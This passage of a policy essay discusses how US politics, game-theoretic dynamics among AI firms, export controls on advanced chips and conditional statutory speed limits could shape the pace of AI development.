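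Congress may disagree with him. The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, starting in January 2027. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. The administration has opposed binding safety mandates, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, so supporters of mandates will need to win Republican votes or attach them to a larger bill that the president cannot easily veto.

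Firms in an assurance game need less from a president who is reluctant to regulate. It might be enough for the government to let them make conditional commitments and have outsiders check them, without limiting how fast anyone develops AI. Firms in a prisoner's dilemma would have to wait for a government willing to impose penalties.

A government that insists on building advanced AI could do so cautiously. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a public project that puts safety before speed can encourage private competitors to be more careful too. A public project meant to beat China would be unlikely to have that effect.

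### Firms beyond the law's reach

An American speed limit on AI development would not bind developers in China, and American firms might move their work abroad to escape it. As long as developers not bound by it could catch up, the limit would gain only as much time as the American lead allowed.

But governments have some power over foreign developers. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based. Advanced chips give the United States more leverage. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A bill in Congress would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Similar controls could make it harder for an American firm to move its training abroad.

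But enforcement has been inconsistent. By May 2026, the same department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of that chip model.

A statute could also take the form of a conditional commitment. It might limit American firms only while the best foreign developer was more than two months behind. The firms would give up part of their lead but keep enough to start racing again before anyone overtook them. The government would need a reliable estimate of the gap, one that included models foreign developers had finished but not released.
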